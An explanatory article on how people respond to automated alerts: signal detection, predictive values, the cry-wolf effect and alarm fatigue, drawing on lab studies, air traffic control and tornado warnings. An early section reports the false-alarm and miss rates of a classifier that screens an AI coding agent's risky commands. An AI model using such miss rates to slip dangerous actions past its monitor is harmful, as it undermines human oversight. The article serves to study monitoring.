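# How People Respond to Automated Alerts: Information Seeking and Alarm Fatigue

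## Alerts, their errors and the responses open to people

An automated alert is a signal from a machine that a condition needing attention may be present. Hospital monitors give alerts when a patient's heart rate leaves a set range, cockpit instruments when ice may be forming, and security software when network traffic resembles an intrusion. Newer detectors monitor AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and flag commands that could do damage. "Alarm" is the older word and suits devices that make a sound. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the engineering literature that covers any audible or visible sign of an "abnormal condition requiring a response". A person usually has to respond, and that response is far less predictable than the signal.

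### From event to response

When a fire starts in a kitchen, smoke drifts into the smoke detector in the hallway. A sensor measures how dense the smoke is, and the siren sounds when the reading passes a fixed threshold. Somebody upstairs hears it and has to decide what to do. Hospital monitors and network security software involve the same sequence of event, reading, threshold, alert and human response.

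A smoke alarm detects fire indirectly, by measuring smoke. Burnt toast makes plenty of smoke, while a fire smouldering behind a closed door may send very little into the hallway. Harmless and dangerous situations therefore produce overlapping readings, and no threshold fully separates them.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical framework for detection problems, sorts a detector's results into four outcomes. A hit is an alert when the condition is present, and a miss is silence when it is present. A false alarm is an alert when the condition is absent, and a correct silence (usually called a "correct rejection" in the technical literature) is silence when it is absent. Two rates summarise the detector's performance: the hit rate is the share of cases with the condition that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without it that do so.

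Lowering a smoke detector's threshold catches smaller fires earlier but causes more false alarms from things like toast, while raising it reduces false alarms but lets some fires grow. Because changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, reducing both requires a better sensor or more information. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, write that most designers follow a fail-safe approach and try to keep misses to a minimum, so most detectors err towards alerting.

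Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a measured example of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Claude Code is the AI company's programming agent, and a separate model, the classifier, screens the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The classifier's fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from real use and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Anthropic added a stage rather than moving a threshold, but because the second stage can only clear flagged actions, it removes some correct alarms along with the false ones. The miss rates are rough because the set held only 52 dangerous actions.

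### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The hit rate gives the chance of an alert when the condition is present. A person who has just received an alert needs the reverse, the chance that the condition is present given the alert. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of alerts that are true. It depends on the two rates above and also on the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs among all the cases monitored:

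PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts true alerts as a share of all cases, and the bottom line adds the false ones.

Suppose that an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the detector has a hit rate of 90%. (This rate is realistic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in one test.) The detector gives 9 true alerts. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only 9 of about 509 alerts are true, a PPV of just under 2%. A perfect hit rate would barely help, because it would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms alongside the 9 true alerts, raising the PPV to about 47%.

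Raising the threshold alone will not achieve that improvement. Signal detection theory usually assumes that readings from harmless and dangerous cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and it measures a detector's sensitivity by the distance between them. On that assumption, if a detector has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, raising its threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% also lowers the hit rate to about 43%.

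| Per 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous | Original detector | Same detector, higher threshold | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | about 43% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| True alerts | 9 | about 4 | 9 |
| Misses | 1 | about 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 10 | about 10 |
| PPV | about 2% | about 30% | about 47% |

At the same base rate, Anthropic's cautious first stage alone would have a PPV of about 1%, and the two stages together would have a PPV of about 17%.

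Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this argument to warnings in cars. Engineers could already build collision detectors with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. But collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings would precede one, and experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings. In a broader paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) wrote that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automated systems. They attributed many of these false alarms to designers who had set the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering the base rate.

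The base-rate problem can be even worse in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate when making such judgments. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson admits surprised him too.

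The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. For the original detector in the table, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 98% of the alerts are false. Some technical papers, including Axelsson's, use the term in both senses.

The negative predictive value, or NPV, is the share of silences that are correct. With the original detector, about 9,490 of 9,491 silences are correct, so the NPV is above 99.9%, but 99.9% of the actions were harmless to begin with. As a condition becomes rarer, PPV falls and NPV tends to rise. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this property in their experiments. By changing only how often faults occurred, they produced alarms with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9 and NPVs from 0.98 to 0.41. They also argue that predictive values matter more than hit rates for the study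 of behaviour, because people who work with a detector can learn from experience, more or less accurately, how often its alerts are true, but have no comparable way of learning its hit rate or false-alarm rate.

### Acting, checking and ignoring

A person who hears a smoke alarm can leave the house, check the kitchen, or go back to sleep. Manzey and colleagues describe the same options for operators of industrial systems, who can comply with an alarm, cross-check it or ignore it. People have a similar choice when the alarm is silent, though they seldom notice that they are making it. They can trust the silence and go to sleep, check the kitchen before bed anyway, or take a precaution regardless of the detector, such as shutting off the gas every night.

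In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer named two of these responses compliance and reliance, the terms researchers now use. Compliance means acting on an alert as if the condition were present, and reliance means taking no action while the detector is silent, as if the condition were absent. Checking means looking for further information before deciding, and it can follow an alert or a silence. Participants in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment rechecked silences more often than alerts.

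In theory, compliance should follow PPV and reliance should follow NPV, because each value describes the evidence the person has at that moment. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this division in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* and found only partial support for it, because reliance also changed with PPV. They measured compliance and reliance as shifts from the same person's unaided decisions, since a person who would have acted without an alert is not complying with one.

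When no check is possible, a rational person would compare expected harms. Acting on every alert is worthwhile if PPV multiplied by the harm of neglecting a real condition exceeds (1 − PPV) multiplied by the harm of a needless response. For the original detector in the table, neglecting a dangerous action would have to do more than about 55 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. The harm from a deleted production database easily exceeds that threshold, while the harm from an untidy folder does not. It can therefore be reasonable to act on alerts from a detector with a low PPV, and people who dismiss a large share of alerts are not necessarily careless. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that many overrides in medicine are appropriate because the clinician knows something that the electronic record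 lacks.

People often cannot check whether an alert is true. Manzey and colleagues give the examples of remote smoke detectors and cockpit icing alerts, where nobody can inspect the condition directly. When a check is possible, they describe a two-step decision in which people act on an alert immediately if it seems very likely to be true, ignore it immediately if it seems very unlikely, and otherwise check first. Checking takes time from other work. At two minutes an alert, checking all 509 alerts from the original detector would take about 17 hours and find 9 dangerous actions, while checking the better detector's 19 alerts would take less than 40 minutes. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, write that operators of an unreliable alarm system harm safety if they ignore its alarms and lose productivity if they check them all.

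Some true alerts require no action. If a cook is already smothering a small fire in a pan, the siren reports a real fire but is only a nuisance. For Herdt and colleagues, whether an alarm is false depends on whether the event is real, and whether it is a nuisance depends on its value to the operator. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, make a similar distinction for collision warnings. They define false alarms as random activations that the driver cannot interpret, and unnecessary alarms as those that occur in situations the algorithm classes as hazardous but the driver does not. "Nonactionable" covers every alert that requires no action, whether it is false or true but unimportant, so published percentages of nonactionable alerts are not percentages of detector errors.

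### What "alarm fatigue" bundles together

People who receive many alerts often start responding slowly or not at all, which is usually called alarm fatigue. The term has no settled definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave only a loose description or no formal definition. Its own working definition combines "sensory overload, emotional strain, and a gradual desensitization or reduced responsiveness". According to *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026), the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses likewise defines it as a sensory overload that results in desensitisation. Such definitions group several causes with their effect. At least three processes could produce the weaker response, and they lead to different predictions.

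Learned distrust depends on a detector's accuracy. A person who has met many false alarms from a detector concludes that its next alert is probably false too, and responds less, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. People should stop responding to a detector that is always wrong even if it sounds only twice a month, but keep responding to one that sounds hourly if it is nearly always right. In network security, Axelsson expected a low PPV to "teach" the officer on duty to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He stated this as a belief, since nobody had yet tested it in that setting. If distrust is the cause, people should respond more once they have seen the detector improve, and a new sound or colour should make little difference.

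In habituation, people pay less attention to a stimulus because it keeps recurring, whether or not it is accurate. Drivers can stop noticing a seat-belt chime even if it is correct every time. A habituated person may sincerely say that they trust the alert, because habituation reduces their attention to it rather than their belief in it. Changing the alert's appearance, or going without it for a period, should restore attention even if the detector is no more accurate.

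Overload occurs when more alerts arrive than a person can deal with alongside the rest of the job. Even an accurate alert that the person has never seen before can go unanswered because it came with twenty others. Michels and colleagues accordingly count an excess of true alarms among the triggers of alarm fatigue. If overload is the cause, responses should vary with the load from hour to hour and recover as soon as it lightens, even if the detector's track record and the look of its alerts stay the same.

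People can distrust alerts without feeling strained by them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant said that the alerts in the hospital's record system were not effective and staff did not rely on them, so there was "no fatigue involved".

Ancker and colleagues compared overload with desensitisation. They note that overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts and lighter or simpler work, whereas desensitisation calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look. The records of 112 clinicians fitted their overload account better. However, that account includes the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones, and they used repeated alerts for the same patient as a stand-in for uninformative ones. A clinician who accepts fewer alerts as repeats increase might be overloaded, but might also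 have learned that repeats are worthless or have stopped seeing them.

The three causes rarely occur separately in everyday settings, because a single change to a detector tends to affect all of them. If the false-alarm rate in the worked example rises from 0.1% to 5% while the hit rate stays at 90%, the PPV drops from 47% to 2% and the number of alerts grows from 19 to 509. People then see more false alerts, more repetitions and more alerts per hour. To find out which of these weakened their response, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other two constant.

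## How false alarms and misses change the willingness to act

The cry-wolf effect is named after the fable of a shepherd boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a real wolf appeared. Researchers on industrial alarms and on weather warnings still cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book on the subject, *Cry Wolf* (1984). People in experiments react less uniformly than the villagers in the fable. Some respond more slowly, others respond to only some of the alarms, and many also begin to doubt the detector when it gives no alarm.

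### How response falls with the share of true alerts

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people in a laboratory reacted to warnings with different PPVs. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above, even though about six in ten warnings were false at 0.39. They mostly responded slowly at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

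Response times show hesitation but not outright refusal, which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) counted in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding psychomotor task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, each with its own colour and cockpit sound. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. In his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), which describes a sample of the same size and the same three reliabilities, Bliss reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed response rates.

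### What probability matching costs

Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it is never the cheapest policy for someone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose that 60 of every 100 alerts are true and that a person answers 60 of them, chosen blindly. On average, the 40 ignored alerts include 24 true ones, and the 60 answered alerts include 24 false ones. If M is the cost of ignoring a true alert, F the cost of responding to a false one, and q the share of alerts answered, then

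expected cost per 100 alerts = 60 × (1 − q) × M + 40 × q × F

This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at one end, where the person answers either every alert or none. The costs determine which end.

| Cost of ignoring a true alert | Cost of a needless response | Answer all | Answer 60% | Answer none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 264 | 600 |
| 1 | 3 | 120 | 96 | 60 |

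When a needless response and an ignored true alert cost the same, matching is somewhat worse than answering every alert. When an ignored true alert costs ten times as much as a needless response, matching costs more than six times as much as answering every alert. Ignoring every alert is cheapest when a needless response costs more than one and a half times as much as an ignored true alert, as it might if each response shuts down a factory. At exactly one and a half times, matching, answering every alert and ignoring every alert all cost the same.

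The argument fails if the person can guess which alerts are false. Someone who ignored exactly the 40 false ones would make no mistakes, but would look like a probability matcher in a simple count of responses. Bliss later reviewed several of his own experiments with PPVs between 0.5 and 0.75. According to Manzey and colleagues, he found that at most 12% of participants responded all-or-none when they could look up other evidence about an alarm, compared with as many as 52% when they could not. Some of what looks like matching may therefore be people using what they know about individual alerts.

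In the first of Manzey and colleagues' four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system assessed containers of the finished product. The students could not check whether the system was right. Each worked with a system that had one of five positive predictive values (PPVs), the proportion of alarms that are correct. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the experimenters then told them exactly how often the system was right. Students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the best policy was to answer every alarm when the PPV was above 0.5 and none when it was below.

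Average response rates rose with PPV, from about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 to nearly all alarms at 0.7 and 0.9. Up to a PPV of 0.5, the averages looked like probability matching, but the individual records did not. Of the 35 students with PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 3 answered almost all of them, and 16 fell in between. Averaging people who ignore every alarm with people who answer many can produce a response rate that few of them actually show. Across all five conditions, 35 of the 56 students were all-or-none responders, far more than the 10% that Bliss and colleagues had reported.

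Students who mixed their responses tended to answer more alarms than matching would require. At a PPV of 0.3, for instance, five students answered 47% on average. If they chose which ones at random, this would earn about 5 points per hundred alarms, while ignoring every alarm would earn 80. (At a PPV of exactly 0.5, which seven of the mixers had, every policy has the same expected score.) Manzey and colleagues think that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise. This reluctance also reduced the students' other work, since those with low PPVs, who answered fewer alarms, completed more of a concurrent arithmetic task.

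### Whether false alarms also damage trust in silence

All these results concern compliance. In principle, false alarms need not reduce reliance, however many there are. A night guard whose camera system beeps at every passing cat but has never missed a person has good reason to respond slowly to beeps and to leave the screens unwatched between them. If the system instead never beeped at cats but missed half the burglars, the guard should respond immediately to every beep and watch the screens the rest of the time. If people behaved this way, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

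Meyer's distinction between the two responses grew out of an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001). Participants partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but, contrary to the ideal, kept responding to invalid warnings throughout. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when the display merged the warning with the continuous information participants were judging.

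Early tests of the division between compliance and reliance, in which pilots flew simulated drones, suggested that false alarms also damaged reliance. The evidence was statistically weak, partly because pilots typically met only two or three errors of each kind. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007) therefore designed a test with many more errors in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group worked unaided. The others had an automated aid that spoke an alert when it detected a failure. Depending on the group, the aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Participants with an imperfect aid knew in advance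 which kind of mistake it would make.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Seconds to respond after a true alert | 0.91 (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

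Misses had the effect the theory predicted. Students whose aid often missed failures still responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid, and they watched the gauge so closely that they caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alerts, which made them slower than students with no aid. Yet they eventually agreed with 93% of the true alerts. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was mostly double-checking, and the checking was imperfect, since they also accepted 35% of the false alerts.

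Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the joystick task only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Average error was 243 in the group whose aid was prone to false alarms, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. The miss-prone group averaged 182, but its difference from the false-alarm group was not statistically significant. The false-alarm group's high error was surprising because its aid never missed a failure, so users could have left the gauge alone until they received an alert. The false alarms had made them watch the gauge even when the aid was silent.

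Users of the aid prone to false alarms may have glanced at the gauge before an alert to prepare, rather than because they distrusted the aid's silence. The aid gave a spoken alert in 72 of the 80 trials, so they could expect to have to judge one nearly every time. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation, because preparation should have made the eventual decision faster and it was slower. They also allowed that so many spoken alerts might simply have been disruptive. The result also calls for caution because the groups were small, with seven people in the miss-prone group after one exclusion and eight in each of the others.

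Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same asymmetry in an experiment in which 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3 with the help of red and green cues, neither of which was ever perfectly reliable. Lowering the PPV from 0.95 to 0.75 while the NPV stayed at 0.9 eliminated reliance, so students no longer treated a green cue as a reason to decide that the digit was absent. Lowering the NPV by the same amount had no detectable effect on compliance. Rice (2009), whose participants looked for weapons in aerial photographs, found a more symmetrical pattern. False alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each also reduced the other response somewhat.

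In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, all the students let containers pass when the light was green, even when nine alarms in ten were false. But these students had no gauge to check, so they could have shown distrust only by reworking a container blindly, a much more drastic step than glancing at a gauge. False alarms may make people keep watch when there is no alarm without making them act.

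Studies disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more damage, so the evidence does not establish that designers should prefer misses. Dixon and colleagues had concluded that false alarms do more damage. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, found that miss-prone alerting was more harmful, and that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task. The relative harm of the two errors probably depends on how hard the raw information is to read and how much attention the other task needs.

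### Two explanations of the asymmetry

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm interrupts them and they soon learn it was false, whereas they may discover a miss late or never. Dixon and colleagues suggested that these conspicuous errors lower people's trust in the whole device, so that they come to see it as error-prone in general. Rice and McCarley (2011) found some support for this in an experiment where the difference between the effects of false alarms and misses shrank when the system did not present its false alarms as explicit messages.

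Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made misses as visible as false alarms, and the asymmetry remained. Their participants saw a coloured cue on every trial, green as well as red, and learned after every decision whether it had been correct. This suggests that a difference in visibility doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. The asymmetry could still arise because people pay more attention to red cues than to green ones, even when both are equally easy to see.

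The other explanation is that reliance itself is easily lost. A person who relies on the system's silence risks missing a real emergency, and people may fear this so much that any loss of trust makes them start watching for themselves. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that compliance fell by about a quarter when PPV, the share of alerts that are correct, dropped from 0.9 to 0.7. Reliance fell by about as much when NPV, the share of silences that are correct, dropped only from 0.98 to 0.93.

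Fear of missing something should matter more when the stakes are higher. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 72 students, who could look at an image again for a small penalty. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. In the cancer version, a system prone to false alarms led people to re-check both its alerts and its silences. In the sorting version, people re-checked far less, and false alarms no longer led them to re-check silences. When a system's alerts and silences were equally trustworthy, each correct 80% of the time, people still re-checked its silences more than its alerts.

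Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their evidence favours fragile reliance but does not settle the matter. Their manipulation was imperfect because people in the sorting version were still looking for a digit, so "tissue B" still meant that they had found nothing. The two explanations could also both be true if conspicuous false alarms lower trust and fear of omissions makes people respond by watching more closely. A designer who blamed visibility would make false alarms less obtrusive, while one who blamed fear of omissions would give people better reason to believe that no alarm means no problem.

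### Air traffic controllers

Laboratory participants are mostly students who use an unfamiliar detector for about an hour, whereas air traffic controllers work with theirs for years. Controllers' radar software issues a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together, and investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in recorded data on 495 alerts from American centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

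Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. This alone does not show distrust, because they also had more alerts that needed no answer. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these controllers neglected true alerts or responded to them later. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper on 497 alerts at five facilities, reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common. In many cases, controllers had turned an aircraft before the alert came. They relied more on the system when the geometry of a conflict was hard to picture.

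This is good evidence that experienced people can tolerate many false alerts, though it contradicts the laboratory findings less than it first seems to. A false-alert share of 28% to 58% means a PPV of 0.42 to 0.72. Getty and colleagues found prompt responses throughout that range and slow ones only at 0.25. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment did slow down at a PPV of 0.56, but they had to read a difficult gauge before they could judge an alert. With only five facilities to compare, a moderate effect of the false-alert rate could also easily go undetected.

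Other counts suggest that many controllers work with much worse alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American en-route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. The estimates relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they can't be used to judge whether controllers were right to ignore the alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* also found that most alerts received no response, and that many were very brief. The most extreme case is West African upper airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from eleven months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). With a PPV below 1%, that airspace would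 test the cry-wolf effect far more severely than the American centres did.

### Tornado warnings

The United States National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By this standard, about three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false. Weather researchers call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals 1 − PPV.

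Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the country from 1986 to 2004 to test whether similar tornadoes did more harm where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. Their statistical model accounted for other influences, such as tornado strength and warning time. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held whether they calculated the ratio over larger or smaller areas and over longer or shorter periods.

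Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are indirect evidence about behaviour. The study did not measure whether people took shelter, and places with poor warnings may differ from others in ways the model left out. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) collected more direct evidence for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* by surveying people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. The actual false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county predicted whether they had taken protective action, which is consistent with Simmons and Sutter's result, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were.

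This combination is puzzling because, if false warnings change behaviour by teaching people that warnings are unreliable, those who have received more of them should know it. The respondents had little chance to learn the official figure, since the Weather Service does not announce afterwards that a warning was false. They also disagreed about what a false alarm was. Some counted any forecast that failed to come true, some thought of a siren going off by accident, and others did not know. Experience may change behaviour without leaving a belief that people can report, or counties with high false alarm ratios may share some other feature that discourages sheltering.

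A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), combined four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern states with five years of warning records. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether respondents took protective action. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and the false-alarm ratio they perceived was again unrelated to the actual one. Oddly, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter, as were people who thought the alerts were more accurate.

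The null result deserves some weight because the sample was large, but an effect would have been hard to detect in this region. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false. Comparing counties that nearly all have very high ratios provides little evidence of what would happen if the ratio fell to 40%. Lim and colleagues also relied on an online panel's recollections, whereas Trainor and colleagues interviewed people soon after a particular storm.

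Controlled experiments on weather decisions have not resolved the disagreement. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment in which people exposed to a forecast system prone to false alarms invested less in protection when it issued a warning. Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) experiment on winter weather warnings. The trade magazine Insurance Journal (2015) covered it under a headline saying that crying wolf "erodes public compliance", while Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against the effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly change compliance. Both interpretations could be fair, since a large number of false alarms might reduce compliance in a way that a modest decrease in false alarms does not reverse.

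### Why the field results differ from the laboratory

Air traffic controllers probably fared so well mainly because they had independent evidence. They watch the same aircraft that the software tracks and often see a conflict coming first, so they can dismiss a false alert based on the radar screen rather than the system's track record. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had only the track record to go on. People under a tornado warning are somewhere in between, because they can look at the sky or turn on the television but cannot see much outside at night.

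The stakes also matter. In the all-or-none calculation, a change in PPV should alter behaviour only if it changes whether responding is worthwhile. When 75% of warnings are false, taking shelter is worthwhile if being caught unprotected is more than three times as bad as sheltering for nothing. When 87% are false, it must be nearly seven times as bad. If residents consider it far worse than that, they should take shelter in both places, and a survey comparing the two would find no cry-wolf effect. The threshold for a single household is considerably higher than these figures, since even a tornado that touches down misses most of the homes in the warned area. Students who stand to lose two points have no comparable reason to keep responding.

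People may also forgive an error they can understand. An air traffic controller who has just turned one aircraft away from another knows that the software gives an alert because it is still projecting the old course. If a storm misses a family who were warned about it but flattens a barn in the next county, the family may count the warning as a near miss, although the official record could list it as a false alarm. Unlike a random beep, alerts like these show that the detector responds to real danger. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) argues that high false-alarm ratios weaken anticipatory action over time, but that openness from the agencies can reduce scepticism.

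False alarms also came much faster in Dixon and colleagues' experiment than they do with tornado warnings. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid met 32 in 40 minutes and learned after each trial whether they had been right. Households get tornado warnings far apart, mixed in with other storms, and aren't told afterwards whether each warning was correct. If distrust depends on counting errors, they have much less evidence to base it on.

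The disagreement has practical consequences for tornado warnings. The Weather Service has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms since 2012, and its false-alarm ratio has fallen, but it also warns of a smaller share of tornadoes and gives people less time to prepare. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that reducing false alarms has merit even if it means some missed storms and shorter notice. If he and Sutter are right about how strongly false alarms affect casualties, this tradeoff may save lives. But if the null result from the Southeast holds more widely, people would have taken shelter despite the false alarms, and the tradeoff mainly reduces their warning time.

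## Checking an alert before acting

A nurse who hears a heart monitor alarm can walk over and look at the patient, and an engineer who sees a pressure warning can read the gauge. People who can check an alert can distrust it without ignoring it, so a poor detector may waste their time rather than cause missed emergencies. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study, for example, looked at the gauge before agreeing with an aid prone to false alarms. How much time people lose depends on whether they check only the alerts that are in doubt or nearly all of them, however accurate the detector is.

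### A chemical plant with raw data

Wiczorek and Meyer report that in experiments starting with Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996), people who could check the alarms of a system with a low PPV checked most of them instead of ignoring them. Gérard and Manzey (2010) also found that access to the underlying data reduced the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues then studied how being able to check alarms changed people's responses over a wide range of PPVs. They used the same simulated chemical plant in which many students whose alarms had low PPVs had ignored nearly every alarm when they could not check.

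Eighty new students took part, 16 at each of five PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. After the alarm system assessed a container, students could rework it, let it pass, or open a heat image that always showed whether the system was right. Checking the image took about eight seconds and kept them from working on the arithmetic task, which also earned points. A correct decision about a container again earned two points and a wrong one lost two.

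Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and least at 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who ignores every alarm at a PPV of 0.1 is wrong one time in ten, as often as someone who acts on every alarm at 0.9. At 0.9, the students' most common response was to act at once, although only four or five of the 16 did so almost every time and the others checked a substantial share of alarms first. But at 0.1, students kept checking almost every alarm, even though nine checks in ten showed that the alarm was false. No student at the two lowest PPVs ignored nine or more alarms in ten, and across all the groups students ignored fewer alarms as the session went on.

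Students responded correctly more often when alarms were less reliable, because a check removed all doubt and they checked less often when the system was good. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but to only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. At 0.9, they would have scored 90% by acting on every alarm, so they must have let some true alarms pass. The checking that made students accurate at low PPVs also reduced their other work. Those with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed about 61 arithmetic problems for every 100 containers, compared with about 75 in the experiment without checks.

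### Longer checks and busier operators

Manzey and colleagues then made checking more demanding in two experiments, each with 60 students. In one, students had to inspect a container's pressure as well as its temperature, which lengthened a check from about 8 seconds to about 14. They checked somewhat less overall, but the way their checking varied with PPV hardly changed, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms.

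The other 60 students had the same eight-second check but also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. This extra task partly restored the cry-wolf effect. When the alarms had a PPV of 0.1, students ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, students acted on most alarms without checking them.

| PPV | Most common response with no check available | With an 8-second check | With a 14-second check | With an 8-second check and an extra task |
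|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Evenly split between acting and ignoring | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Act | Check | Check | Act |
| 0.9 | Act | Act | Act | Act |

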